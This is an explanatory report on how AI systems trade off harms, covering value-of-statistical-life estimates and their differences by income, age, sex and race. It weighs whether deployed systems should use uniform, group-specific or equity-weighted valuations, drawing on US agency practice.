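# Uniform or group-specific valuations when an AI system trades off harms

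## What does it mean for an AI system to value harms?

An AI system values harms whenever its choices depend on how bad one outcome is compared with another. Driving software that slows down near a school delays its passengers to lower the chance of hitting a child. A content filter that catches more threats also deletes more harmless jokes. Each of these choices implies an exchange rate, which is how much of one harm the decision-maker accepts to avoid one unit of another.

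Economists and regulators have studied such rates for decades, mostly the rate at which people trade money against the risk of death. Their estimates differ with income, age, sex, ethnicity and country. Anyone who deploys an AI system that weighs harms therefore has to decide whether it should apply one figure to everyone, use a separate figure for each group, or correct the figures for differences in income. The choice affects which people the system protects.

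### Where the exchange rates come from

In the simplest case, designers set the values directly. Suppose engineers assign a penalty of 100,000 points to a collision and 1 point to a minute's delay, and a self-driving car's software picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. The car will wait a minute to remove a collision risk only if that risk is greater than 1 in 100,000. If the engineers halve the collision penalty, this threshold doubles to 1 in 50,000.

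The numbers are often harder to see than that. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, once let owners set a maximum speed. In 2025 Tesla replaced that setting with five "speed profiles", from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A profile governs the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, so an owner who picks one is also choosing how much caution to trade for time, though no screen displays that rate. The profiles also change with software updates. Some owners complain that "Standard" now drives too fast, and others that "Mad Max" drives below the speed limit.

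Developers of language models mostly ask people to judge the model's outputs instead, then train a reward model on those judgments to score new outputs during training. The exchange rates between harms are implicit in those scores. If raters consistently prefer blunt answers to misleading ones, the reward model will give accurate answers higher scores even when they are somewhat rude, though no one has decided how much rudeness is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy.

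AI systems trade off some harms at rates that nobody chose. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between options as travel assistants. They fitted a statistical model to the choices and used it to calculate an implied willingness to pay, meaning the most a person (or here, a model choosing for a person) would give up for a benefit. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) ran a related test on harms. It offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept a wait, a longer distance, hunger or pain on a user's behalf, and defined the price of an inconvenience as the sum at which a model accepts half the time. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more. It seems unlikely that any developer set these prices deliberately.

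### The value of a statistical life

The best-studied exchange rate is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses it to decide whether pollution rules are worth their cost, and EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard calculation. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying over the next year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The VSL is therefore $10 million.

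The same sum works for one person:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ change in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

Analysts and designers use the calculation in reverse, multiplying a VSL by a small change in risk to get the dollar value of that change.

The name "value of a statistical life" misleads people because nobody in the example would pay $10 million to escape certain death, and most could not. EPA has proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk reduction" and stating amounts per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, so $10 million would become $10.

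In *Rethinking the Value of Life*, Broughel calls the distinction between pricing risks and pricing lives "semantics". When a government expects a rule to save two people, it multiplies the value of a statistical life (VSL) by two, however officials describe it. Broughel is right about the multiplication, but the distinction still limits where the figure applies. The rate comes from people's choices about tiny risks, and it can't stay constant as the risk grows. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1-in-10 chance of death would cost each person $1 million. Broughel also notes that people will often pay far more to save a known person, such as a child who has fallen down a well, than an unknown one. A company that sets how cautiously its cars drive is dealing with unknown people, since it knows roughly how many a setting will kill but not which ones.

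### Wages, purchases and surveys

One of the two ways researchers get these valuations is by observing what people do, mainly in the labour market, where dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe ones. In an example from Sunstein (2013), *The value of a statistical life*, workers need an extra $900 to take on a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9 million. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety options provide similar information. These estimates are noisy because a wage reflects many things besides the risk of death, and workers may not know what that risk is.

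Surveys get around this problem by asking people directly, for example, how much they would pay to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of cancer from arsenic in their drinking water. The question isolates the risk, but it is hypothetical, and few people have had to think about anything like it.

The wording of the question also matters, because people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Sunstein imagines people who would pay $25 to remove an existing 1-in-100,000 risk but want $100 to accept a new one. The same people would then have a VSL of $2.5 million or $10 million, depending on the question. Wage studies largely avoid this problem, because the pay gap between a risky job and a safe one is the same whether the worker sees it as money gained by taking the risk or money given up by avoiding it.

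The estimates still vary widely. EPA (2024), in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, bases its central figure on 26 of them, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys. They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. The agency fits a Weibull distribution to them (a skewed curve suited to quantities that can't be negative) and uses the mean, $10.7 million. The standard deviation is $7.2 million. The studies date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA warns that they may reflect outdated preferences.

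The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses a higher value than EPA. The table in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $12.5 million for 2022, the year of EPA's $10.7 million figure, and $14.2 million for 2025. A designer who wants an official US price for a small risk of death therefore has at least two to choose from.

### Whose answers, whose harm, whose money

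Arguments about valuing harms often run together three questions: whose answers are collected, whose harm is being valued, and who pays for avoiding it.

In a wage study, the same worker reveals the preference, bears the risk, and gives up wages for more safety. With driving software, these roles are split among different people. The owner picks the profile, but part of the risk falls on pedestrians and people in other cars, whom nobody asked. More caution takes more time for everyone in the car, while too little can get the owner a speeding ticket, which IT之家 reports that Tesla will not cover. When the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla about the "Mad Max" profile in October 2025, the regulator added that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law, as Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported.

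How useful a valuation is can depend on who pays for the rule. Sunstein contrasts a water rule whose whole cost is added to the bills of the households it protects with a workplace rule that makes poor workers safer while wealthier consumers pay through higher prices. A household's willingness to pay is a sensible guide to whether the water rule helps that household, but workers' willingness to pay is a much weaker guide to whether the workplace rule helps them, because other people pay for their protection.

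Whose harm is at stake matters even more for AI, because "group differences" can refer to two different kinds of disagreement. The value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects what people will pay to reduce their own risk. Poorer people can have a lower VSL and still think every life equally precious, because they have less money and spending on safety means giving up things they need more. Raters who train a reward model usually judge how bad an output would be for whoever receives it, and they don't pay to prevent it. When two groups of raters disagree about whether a post is dangerous, they disagree about the post or about what counts as danger.

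This affects what a separate figure for each group could even mean. A group's VSL has an obvious place to go, namely risks to that group. A group's judgment about harms to anyone has no such place. (If women rate a threat as more serious than men do, should the system take it more seriously only when the target is a woman?)

People care about others, so they may pay more for a measure that also protects their neighbours. EPA's Science Advisory Board accepts that willingness to pay for "public" risk reductions can differ from willingness to pay for "private" ones. It found the evidence too limited to justify an adjustment, and advised EPA to use both kinds of estimate without distinguishing them.

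### Deaths against democracy

Some harms have no wage premium or market price to consult. This was a problem for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

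Severity had to cover ten kinds of harm on one scale, from deaths and financial loss to privacy and democratic norms. The researchers ask outright how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and call such judgments difficult. Their scale answers anyway, because each level needs an entry for every kind of harm:

| Level | Physical harm | Democratic norms | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
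| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | Systematic voter suppression | $1 million–$100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Authoritarian takeover | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more |

Saeri and colleagues concede that the entries in a row may not be equivalent. Authoritarian lock-in, for example, might belong beside 100 million deaths rather than 1 million, which would change the exchange rate between lock-in and deaths by a factor of 100.

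The money column has a similar problem. The threshold for "catastrophic" is 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which implies $100,000 per death. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, 1 million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion. The bands are wide and sort harms only roughly, so this comparison is weak evidence. Still, the researchers raised the monetary threshold from $10 billion during pilot testing, partly because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change was reasonable, but it unintentionally multiplied the implied price of a death by ten.

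These rates feed into the study's main finding, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. The makeup of the expert group also matters, since 68% were men and 79% came from Europe or North America.

### Three ways to handle different answers

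Once answers differ, a deployed system has three main options.

A **pooled valuation** combines everyone's answers into one figure, usually an average, and applies it to everyone. Broughel points out that averaging breaks the link between the figure and the preferences of the particular people it covers, and that this link was the main argument for asking about willingness to pay.

A **group-specific valuation** gives each demographic group a separate figure, taken from that group's own answers. This only partly restores the link between the figure and each person's own valuation, because a group's figure is still an average over people who differ. Sunstein observes that, in principle, every individual has a separate value of a statistical life (VSL), which also varies with the type of risk.

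An **equity-weighted valuation** multiplies each gain and loss by an equity weight, so that a dollar counts for more when a poorer person gains or loses it. A safety measure that poor people must pay for can therefore look worse after weighting.

A uniform valuation is any single figure that applies to everyone affected, and pooling is only one way to arrive at it. A legislature could set the figure by statute, or a company could adopt the highest value that any group reports, on the view that nobody should get less protection than that. EPA's number is uniform, but it averages 26 old studies, mostly of workers, and no one polled the people the rules now protect. Objecting to averaging therefore doesn't by itself rule out a uniform valuation.

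### An example: how cautious should the car be?

The options give different results in a simplified case where a company can make its driving software more cautious. The change removes a 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of death for each user and costs each user $60 a year in lost time. Half the users earn $30,000 a year and have a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $3 million. The other half earn $120,000 and have a VSL of $12 million. The pooled VSL, the average of the two, is $7.5 million.

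| Valuation | VSL | Worth of the risk reduction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-income users' own | $3 million | $30 | $60 |
| Higher-income users' own | $12 million | $120 | $60 |
| Pooled | $7.5 million | $75 | $60 |

Slowing down costs $60 and reduces the risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so it is worthwhile if the value of a statistical life (VSL) is above $6 million. Any uniform figure above that, including the pooled average and DOT's $14.2 million, makes every car slow down. With group-specific figures, only the higher-income users' cars do. Equity weights require a further decision about how much more a dollar matters to someone on $30,000 than to someone on $120,000.

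The example assumes an income elasticity of VSL of one, meaning that VSL rises by one percent when income does, because both rise fourfold between the groups. It values lost time at the same $60 for both groups, although people who earn more usually put a higher price on an hour. It also assumes that only the users' lives are at risk and that users bear the whole cost of the delay. This leaves out pedestrians in front of the car, who would also have a VSL but no say in the setting.

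## How far do valuations differ between groups, and why?

One person's valuation of a harm can be many times another's. The gaps between groups are widest when people trade money against their own risk of death, and much narrower when they rate how harmful an AI system's output is. These gaps can reflect what people want, but also what they can afford, what employers offer them, or how researchers ask the question.

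### Income

The car example assumed that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises in proportion to income, which means an income elasticity of 1. Published estimates are both lower and higher than that. A summary at VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, lists three meta-analyses (studies that combine many earlier estimates) with elasticities of 0.5 to 0.6, and several other papers with elasticities of 1.5 to 1.7.

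The choice of elasticity matters for the lower-income users in the example. If the average VSL stays at $7.5 million, an elasticity of 0.6 gives them a VSL of about $4.5 million, so removing a 1-in-100,000 risk is worth $45 to them. With an elasticity of 1.7, their VSL is $1.3 million and the same protection is worth $13.

*Heterogeneity in the Value of Life* (Aldy and Smyth, 2014) offers an explanation for the disagreement. Aldy and Smyth simulate 10,000 people from the age of 20. Each year, the simulated people decide how much to work, spend and save, while random shocks change their wages and some of them die. Aldy and Smyth then calculate how much income the survivors would give up for a slightly lower chance of dying in the coming year.

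In the simulation, a 10% higher wage raises VSL by 17%, but 10% more labour income (the wage multiplied by hours worked) raises it by only 6%. The studies may therefore conflict only because they measure income differently. A company that knows its users' hourly wages would need a different elasticity from one that knows their annual pay.

Incomes also diverge as the simulated people age. By age 45, the VSL at the 95th percentile is 12 times that at the 5th.

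### Age

Aldy and Viscusi (2008), in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, estimated how VSL changes over a working life. They used US wage data from 1993 to 2000 and calculated the risk of death on the job separately for each age group in each industry. They then estimated how much more workers earn in riskier jobs, after allowing for education, occupation, region, injury risk and other differences.

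For workers aged 35 to 44 in 2000, one extra death per 100,000 workers was associated with 0.36% higher pay. Multiplying that percentage by the group's average hourly wage, 2,000 working hours and 100,000 workers gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.66 million. The VSL was $3.74 million for ages 18 to 24 and $3.43 million for ages 55 to 62.

Part of this rise and fall occurs because wages also rise and fall with age. The percentage premium was highest, at 0.43%, for workers aged 25 to 34, but those aged 35 to 44 earned more, so their VSL was higher in dollars.

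A single year of data also mixes up age with generation. Today's 60-year-olds grew up poorer than today's 40-year-olds and would probably have had a lower VSL at any age. When Aldy and Viscusi adjust for year of birth, VSL peaks at $7.8 million at age 46 and falls to about $5 million by 62, compared with about $2 million without the adjustment. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) updates the adjusted figures to $6.1 million at 18, $14.3 million at 46 and $9.4 million at 62, in 2022 dollars.

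The value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with age before it falls, whereas it would fall steadily from birth if it depended only on remaining years. Aldy and Viscusi suggest that it rises at first because young workers can't borrow against future earnings, so they have little to spend on safety. The amount people will pay per remaining year of life peaks at age 54, even later than VSL does.

Wage studies provide no estimates for children or retired people. For children, researchers look at what parents spend, and the estimates vary widely. Kniesner and Viscusi cite one study of child car seats that implies a VSL of $1.4 million and another that implies $6.4 million to $11.5 million.

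### Sex and race

Civilian wage studies find a lower value of a statistical life (VSL) for women than for men, and for Black workers than for White workers. *Racial Differences in Labor Market Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi, 2003) found that both Black and White workers earned extra pay for risk, but Black workers earned less of it, although their jobs were somewhat more dangerous.

In a simulation by Aldy and Smyth, White participants' value of a statistical life was nearly double Black participants' at its peak. To find the cause, they simulated one population with White workers' wages and Black workers' life expectancy, and another with the reverse. Raising Black participants' survival rates to White levels closed less than 10% of the gap, so wages accounted for almost all of it. Wages also explained most of the gap between men and women, which would have been wider if women did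 not live longer.

These results are less informative than they look because the simulated groups differ only in wages and survival. The model leaves out other possible causes of the differences in valuations, such as employers who pay some workers less for the same danger.

In *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021) studied 430,000 US Army soldiers who decided between 2002 and 2010 whether to re-enlist. The Army offered bonuses that varied by occupation and over time, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan changed the risk of death. For infantrymen, the four-year risk rose from 3.5 to 24.6 deaths per 1,000 soldiers between 2002 and 2007.

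An extra $1,000 of bonus raised the chance of re-enlistment by 0.46 percentage points, and an extra death per 1,000 soldiers lowered it by 0.26 points. An extra bonus of about $565 therefore offset an extra 1-in-1,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of roughly $565,000. In most of the study's models, the average VSL was between $500,000 and $900,000, less than a tenth of typical civilian estimates.

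The usual gaps by sex and race also reversed:

| Comparison | Civilian wage studies | Simulation | US Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's VSL relative to men's | 0.75 | 0.87 | About 2.1, against men in noncombat jobs |
| Black people's VSL relative to White people's | Below 0.6 | About half at its peak | Higher median |

The Army estimate for women was $1.4 million, against $670,000 for men in noncombat jobs and $449,000 for men in combat jobs. The ranges run from $526,000 to $2.3 million for women and from just below zero to $1.34 million for noncombat men, so the difference between women and noncombat men could plausibly be due to chance.

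### Judgments about AI harms

Differences between groups are smaller when people rate AI outputs, which doesn't require them to pay for anything. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset of ratings of 1,000 text prompts and the images that AI models generated from them. The 637 raters were split about evenly among 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each rater scored about 50 images on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful".

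If a random Black rater and a random White rater judge how harmful an image is to them personally, the Black rater gives the higher score with probability 0.57. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference. Women score higher than men with probability 0.55, and raters aged 18 to 27 score higher than those aged 44 and over with probability 0.503. All three differences are statistically significant, but with almost 32,000 ratings even a trivial difference can reach significance.

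The raters disagreed a great deal overall, with an agreement score of 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rastogi and colleagues had favoured images on which trained safety raters were split, so people would probably agree more about ordinary images.

Larger gaps appear in a survey of privacy harms. *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) asked 400 college and university students about AI systems that infer personal data. The survey was split evenly between software that predicts which students will drop out and software that picks job candidates. Each student saw one version and rated 14 possible harms for six kinds of data, from −2 (strongly disagree that the harm would occur) to 2 (strongly agree).

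In the dropout version, women were more worried than men about many of the harms. The largest gap was over the privacy of their emotional state, where women averaged 1.00 and men 0.28. In the hiring version, the researchers found no significant differences between men and women.

The difference between White and non-White students changed direction between dropout prediction and hiring. Non-White students were more worried that motivation would be an unreliable basis for predicting dropout, averaging 0.20 against −0.26 for White students. For hiring, White students were more worried, averaging 0.08 against −0.33. Different students answered the two versions, and with so many comparisons some of this may be chance. Still, it would be hard to pick one "non-White valuation" of this harm to build into a system.

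### Can a language model answer for people?

Surveys are slow and expensive, so a developer might ask a language model instead. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested this with GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model. They wrote 28 short life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They showed people pairs of these lives and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They collected 29,748 choices from 2,907 people and weighted the sample to match the US adult population. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the human results were public, so it can't have learned those results in training.

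Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, with a correlation of 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned before choosing.

This is partly because people are inconsistent. When respondents saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people behave as if they answered at random 30% of the time. With that noise removed, 20% of people on average still prefer the life that the majority rejects. GPT-5.4 is more consistent and picks the majority's preference in an estimated 86% to 92% of pairs.

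GPT-5.4's exchange rates are less reliable. The study estimated that, when answering directly, the model valued longevity relative to income about 45% more highly than people did, and put about 30% less weight on avoiding hardship at work. Both differences were within the margin of error. When the model reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but it valued longevity relative to income more than twice as highly as people did, a difference too large to put down to chance.

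The researchers also told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another test added the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes. Neither made its answers meaningfully closer to people's. Rastogi and colleagues got a somewhat larger improvement with a small version of Google's Gemma model. Its harm ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.02) at first, and a still weak correlation of 0.23 after they told it which group to represent.

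GPT-5.4 could therefore help to estimate a pooled valuation if someone checks its exchange rates against people's answers, but it is a poor source of group-specific valuations. Its answers also tend to match the majority's, so a developer who replaced respondents with the model would miss the fifth of people who want something else. Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using models to pilot surveys and add precision to human data.

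### What can cause a gap?

If a gap between two groups' valuations would remain even if both had the same money, job offers and information, it probably reflects a difference in preferences. If the gap would disappear, an AI system that follows it may only be repeating a disadvantage.

When valuations are in money, the most obvious cause of differences between groups is ability to pay. A gap with this cause doesn't show that poorer people care less about dying. Ability to pay can also limit young workers' valuations. A 20-year-old who expects to earn well later may want more safety than they can afford now, and would buy it if they could borrow the money.

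Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about something other than money. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, asked 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries to trade years in poverty against years of life. Both the average and the median response implied that people would accept no more than about two years in poverty for one more year of life. Wealth doesn't let a rich respondent offer more years than a poor one, though the two may have very different ideas of what poverty is like.

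Discrimination can produce a gap even between people with the same preferences. The extra pay for a dangerous job depends on what employers offer as well as on what workers want. If employers offer Black workers a smaller premium for the same risk, Black workers will appear to value their lives less. Viscusi interprets the racial gap as a difference in the offers workers face.

Dorman and Boden, writing for the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, point to later wage studies in which Mexican immigrants earned *less* in more dangerous industries. Taken literally, this would mean the immigrants had a negative VSL and would pay to be in danger. It is much more likely that they had little bargaining power. Dorman and Boden argue that if a low premium doesn't show how much Black or immigrant workers value safety, a high premium doesn't show how much White workers value it either.

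That last step doesn't follow, because wages could reflect the preferences of workers with good alternatives but not those of workers without them. Even so, the argument rules out treating the lower figure as a preference. The wider dispute continues. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, criticises a newspaper article for repeating the claim that workers demand higher pay for risk.

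The Army results fit the discrimination explanation well. At any given time, the Army offers the same bonus for the same occupation and term, and soldiers can't negotiate. With equal offers, the gaps by race and sex reverse. This evidence is only suggestive, because soldiers are an unusual group and the comparison by race doesn't adjust for differences in the risks they faced.

Those risks matter because people will pay more to reduce a large risk than a small one. Among men in combat jobs, Greenberg and colleagues estimate a VSL of $180,000 when the four-year risk of death is 1 in 1,000, and $2.02 million when it is 24 in 1,000. Illness seems to have a similar effect. *Health Risk and the Value of Life* (Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif, 2023) found that sick adults would pay more than twice as much as healthy adults for each additional quality-adjusted year of life.

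Two groups with identical attitudes can have different VSLs because one faces more danger. An AI system has good reason to respond to this kind of gap, but it should respond to the danger itself, which it can often measure, rather than to group membership. Differences in danger can't explain the racial gap in VSLs estimated from civilian wages, because Black workers' jobs were more dangerous, which should have raised their VSL.

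The Army study appears to show a real difference in preferences. At the same risk of 8 in 1,000, men in noncombat jobs had a VSL of $2.81 million, compared with $370,000 for men in combat jobs. Both groups had the same employer, and the Army's casualty figures were public. The most likely explanation is that men who mind danger less choose combat jobs. But people do not sort themselves into age or ethnic groups, such as 60-year-olds or Hispanic people, by their attitude to risk.

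Poor information is another possible cause. Workers who don't know that a job is dangerous won't ask for extra pay, and Dorman and Boden note that employers have an incentive to keep them uninformed. Researchers can also misjudge the risk. An earlier study that used industry-wide death rates found that VSL rose with age among workers aged 51 to 65. Aldy and Viscusi found that it fell, and they attribute the difference to their use of separate death rates for each age group.

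When a group is better informed about an AI harm, that is a reason to take its judgement into account for all users. Rastogi and colleagues found that both trained safety raters and automatic filters missed many of the biased images that the study's diverse raters considered harmful. If South Asian raters recognise an insult that other raters don't, the system should treat the image as more harmful for all users, because the image is insulting regardless of who sees it.

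Small changes in the question can also widen or narrow a gap. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful *other people* would find an image, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater fell from 0.57 to 0.53, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man fell from 0.55 to 0.52. A developer could therefore report a larger or smaller group difference from the same raters and images, depending on which question it asked.

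Finally, some of the measured gaps may not be real. DIVE has only about 21 raters in each of its 30 groups. The privacy survey combined Black, Asian and Native American students into one "non-White" category, probably because it had only 35 Asian students and 10 American Indian or Alaska Native ones. Even with national wage data, Aldy and Viscusi found no statistically significant differences in VSL between workers aged 25 to 34, 35 to 44 and 45 to 54 in 2000. A separate figure for every combination of age, sex and ethnicity would mostly be noise.

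### Variation within groups

Even when group averages really differ, people within a group usually differ from each other much more. The largest gender gap in the privacy survey was over the privacy of emotional states, but gender accounts for only about 8% of the variation in those answers, calculated from their averages and spread and assuming equal numbers of men and women. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, a random woman is more worried than a random man about two times in three, so a system that assumed women were always more worried would be wrong about the other third of these pairs.

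DIVE allows a more direct comparison, because Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members of a group agree with outsiders as much as with each other. The ratio was 1.04 for women and 1.12 for Black raters. The highest was about 1.4, for Black raters aged 18 to 27. That difference is noticeable, but overall agreement was so low that even members of this group often disagreed with each other.

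The Army estimates also vary widely. The middle half of soldiers had VSLs between $450,000 and $1.41 million. By comparison, the median for soldiers who had dropped out of high school was just over $300,000 lower than the median for those with a diploma.

Some of this variation is error. About 11% of soldiers had a negative estimated VSL, mostly because the model estimated that danger made them more likely to re-enlist, but few of them can have wanted a higher chance of dying. The inconsistency that Abdel Haq and colleagues measured would similarly make people in the same group look more different in surveys than they are.

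Small differences between groups can matter more once a system averages several answers, because random errors partly cancel out and the group difference remains. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety check, in which five raters score an image and the average decides whether it is safe. They compared panels drawn from one ethnic group with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged between 24 and 28 (around 6%) that the other panels passed, even though it is hard to tell which group an individual rater belongs to from their ratings.

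## Why do governments use one value of life for everyone?

US agencies know that the value of a statistical life (VSL) differs between groups, but they deliberately ignore the differences. When officials expect a rule to prevent 100 deaths, they multiply 100 by the same figure whether the people it protects are rich or poor, men or women, Black or White.

Older methods assigned different values to different people's lives. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life at the victim's expected earnings, according to the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016). By that method, a retired person's life is worth almost nothing. Analysts later switched to willingness to pay, which also varies with income and age, so governments decided separately to use a single figure.

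### The official figures

The Department of Transportation (DOT) assigns every death avoided "a single, nationwide value", regardless of the person's age or income, the mode of travel or the type of risk. If a rule has a distinct effect on infants, disabled passengers or older people, analysts should tell decision-makers but may not change the value.

DOT set its value in 2013 by averaging nine wage studies, which gave $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It left out Aldy and Viscusi's study of age because that study estimated values only for subgroups. Adjustments for inflation and income growth have since raised the figure by 56%, to the current $14.2 million.

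The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same number. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million for each death avoided in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. EPA's official figure is still $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, but its recent rules have used $12 million, according to *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Milford, 2026).

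EPA also applies its figure regardless of age, income or other characteristics, but it treats this as a practical compromise. EPA writes that the VSL would ideally come from the people a policy affects and reflect the risk they face. For a suburban waste site, that would mean asking the exposed residents how much they value reducing their risk of cancer. EPA uses one figure because it lacks the time and money to do such a study for every rule.

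### Income counts over time but not between people

Agencies do raise the VSL as the country gets richer. HHS assumes that real earnings and the VSL will both grow by 1.117% a year, so its figure rises from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for inflation. A death avoided in 2035 therefore counts for about 11% more than one avoided in 2026, but agencies don't use a higher VSL for richer people within the same year.

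On the advice of its Science Advisory Board, EPA also adjusts VSL for future income growth but not for income differences between people. This is a little odd, because the evidence that VSL rises with income comes from comparing richer and poorer people at the same point in time. EPA uses those comparisons to predict what future Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, but not to set different values for richer and poorer people today.

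There is a reasonable defence for raising the value of life as a country gets richer while not varying it by income among people alive at the same time. As the country gets richer, so do the people who pay for a rule, so a higher figure matches what they would choose for themselves. It also doesn't rank anyone above their contemporaries. This defence is much weaker when one analysis covers several countries, as climate assessments do, because some of the people alive at the same time are far poorer than others.

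### Attempts to vary the figure

The best-known attempt in the United States to value lives differently by group concerned older people. In its analysis of the Clear Skies initiative, an air pollution plan from the early 2000s, EPA included an alternative estimate that valued preventing an older person's death at $2.3 million and a younger adult's at $3.7 million. Critics called this the "senior death discount". Kniesner and Viscusi describe the reaction as a "political firestorm", and in 2003 EPA's administrator announced that the agency would stop using the discount.

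The evidence for the adjustment was also weak. EPA had taken it from a single 1985 study. Of the later surveys EPA reviewed, one found that willingness to pay changed significantly after age 70. Another found a 20% drop from that age, but this was not statistically significant.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and window blinds, tried the opposite adjustment. In 2024 it told its analysts to test their results with a doubled value for anyone under 18, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 for reasons given in the Federal Register (2026). The doubling rested on four surveys, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando, that asked about deaths from illness, not from faulty products. The doubling also implied that a person's value halves on their 18th birthday. The Commission worried that courts would strike down rules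 that relied on the higher figure, and that it might neglect older people.

Airline passengers are a harder case because they would pay for the extra safety themselves through their fares. Viscusi argued that this, along with their above-average incomes, justified a higher value of life in aviation. DOT refused and still uses the same value for air and road deaths.

Using one value for everyone can block safety measures that passengers would pay for. Suppose a flight's passengers earn twice the average income. With an income elasticity of 0.55, which the Department of Transportation (DOT) used in 2008 to update older estimates, their value of a statistical life would be about $20.8 million instead of the official $14.2 million. A measure that removes a 1-in-10-million risk of death per flight would then be worth $2.08 to each passenger, but only $1.42 at the official value. If it added $2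 to the fare, it would fail a cost-benefit test at DOT's value even though the passengers would be willing to pay for it.

The largest gap appeared in a 1995 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A chapter on the costs of climate change drew on studies that valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and about $150,000 in poor ones, so ten deaths in a poor country counted as much as one in a rich country. Developing countries objected, but the chapter's economists kept the figures. The summary that governments approved recorded no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

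The economists could reply that the figures described what people would pay, not what their lives were worth. That reply works better when a country is deciding how to spend its own money than it did here, where rich countries had produced most of the emissions and many of the expected victims were poor. A farmer's willingness to pay shows how much of a small income the farmer can spare for safety, and it is hard to see why that amount should determine when other people may put the farmer in danger.

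### Do the reasons for a single value hold up?

Using a single value often makes no difference to the result. If a rule lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, adding up each person's own valuation gives the same total as multiplying the average by the number of people. In the car example from earlier, one lower-income user ($30) and one higher-income user ($120) together value the change at $150, which is twice the pooled figure of $75. For this reason, Kniesner and Viscusi defend the average VSL for policies whose effects spread broadly across the population. Clean air is one example, since a regulator can't clean the air for only one household. Driving software can set a different level of caution for each car, so its designers can't rely on this argument.

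The main moral argument for using one value is that governments owe citizens equal respect, so they shouldn't treat one citizen's death as a smaller loss than another's. The EPA acknowledges the related worry that adjusting the value for characteristics such as age implies support for unequal protection.

A uniform value doesn't produce equal protection, though. Suppose making junctions safer costs $10 million per life saved in the city and $20 million in the countryside. At $14.2 million per life, only the city gets safer junctions. Equal respect allows this because protecting rural residents costs more. It rules out giving poor people less protection when protecting them costs the same, which could happen under group-specific values.

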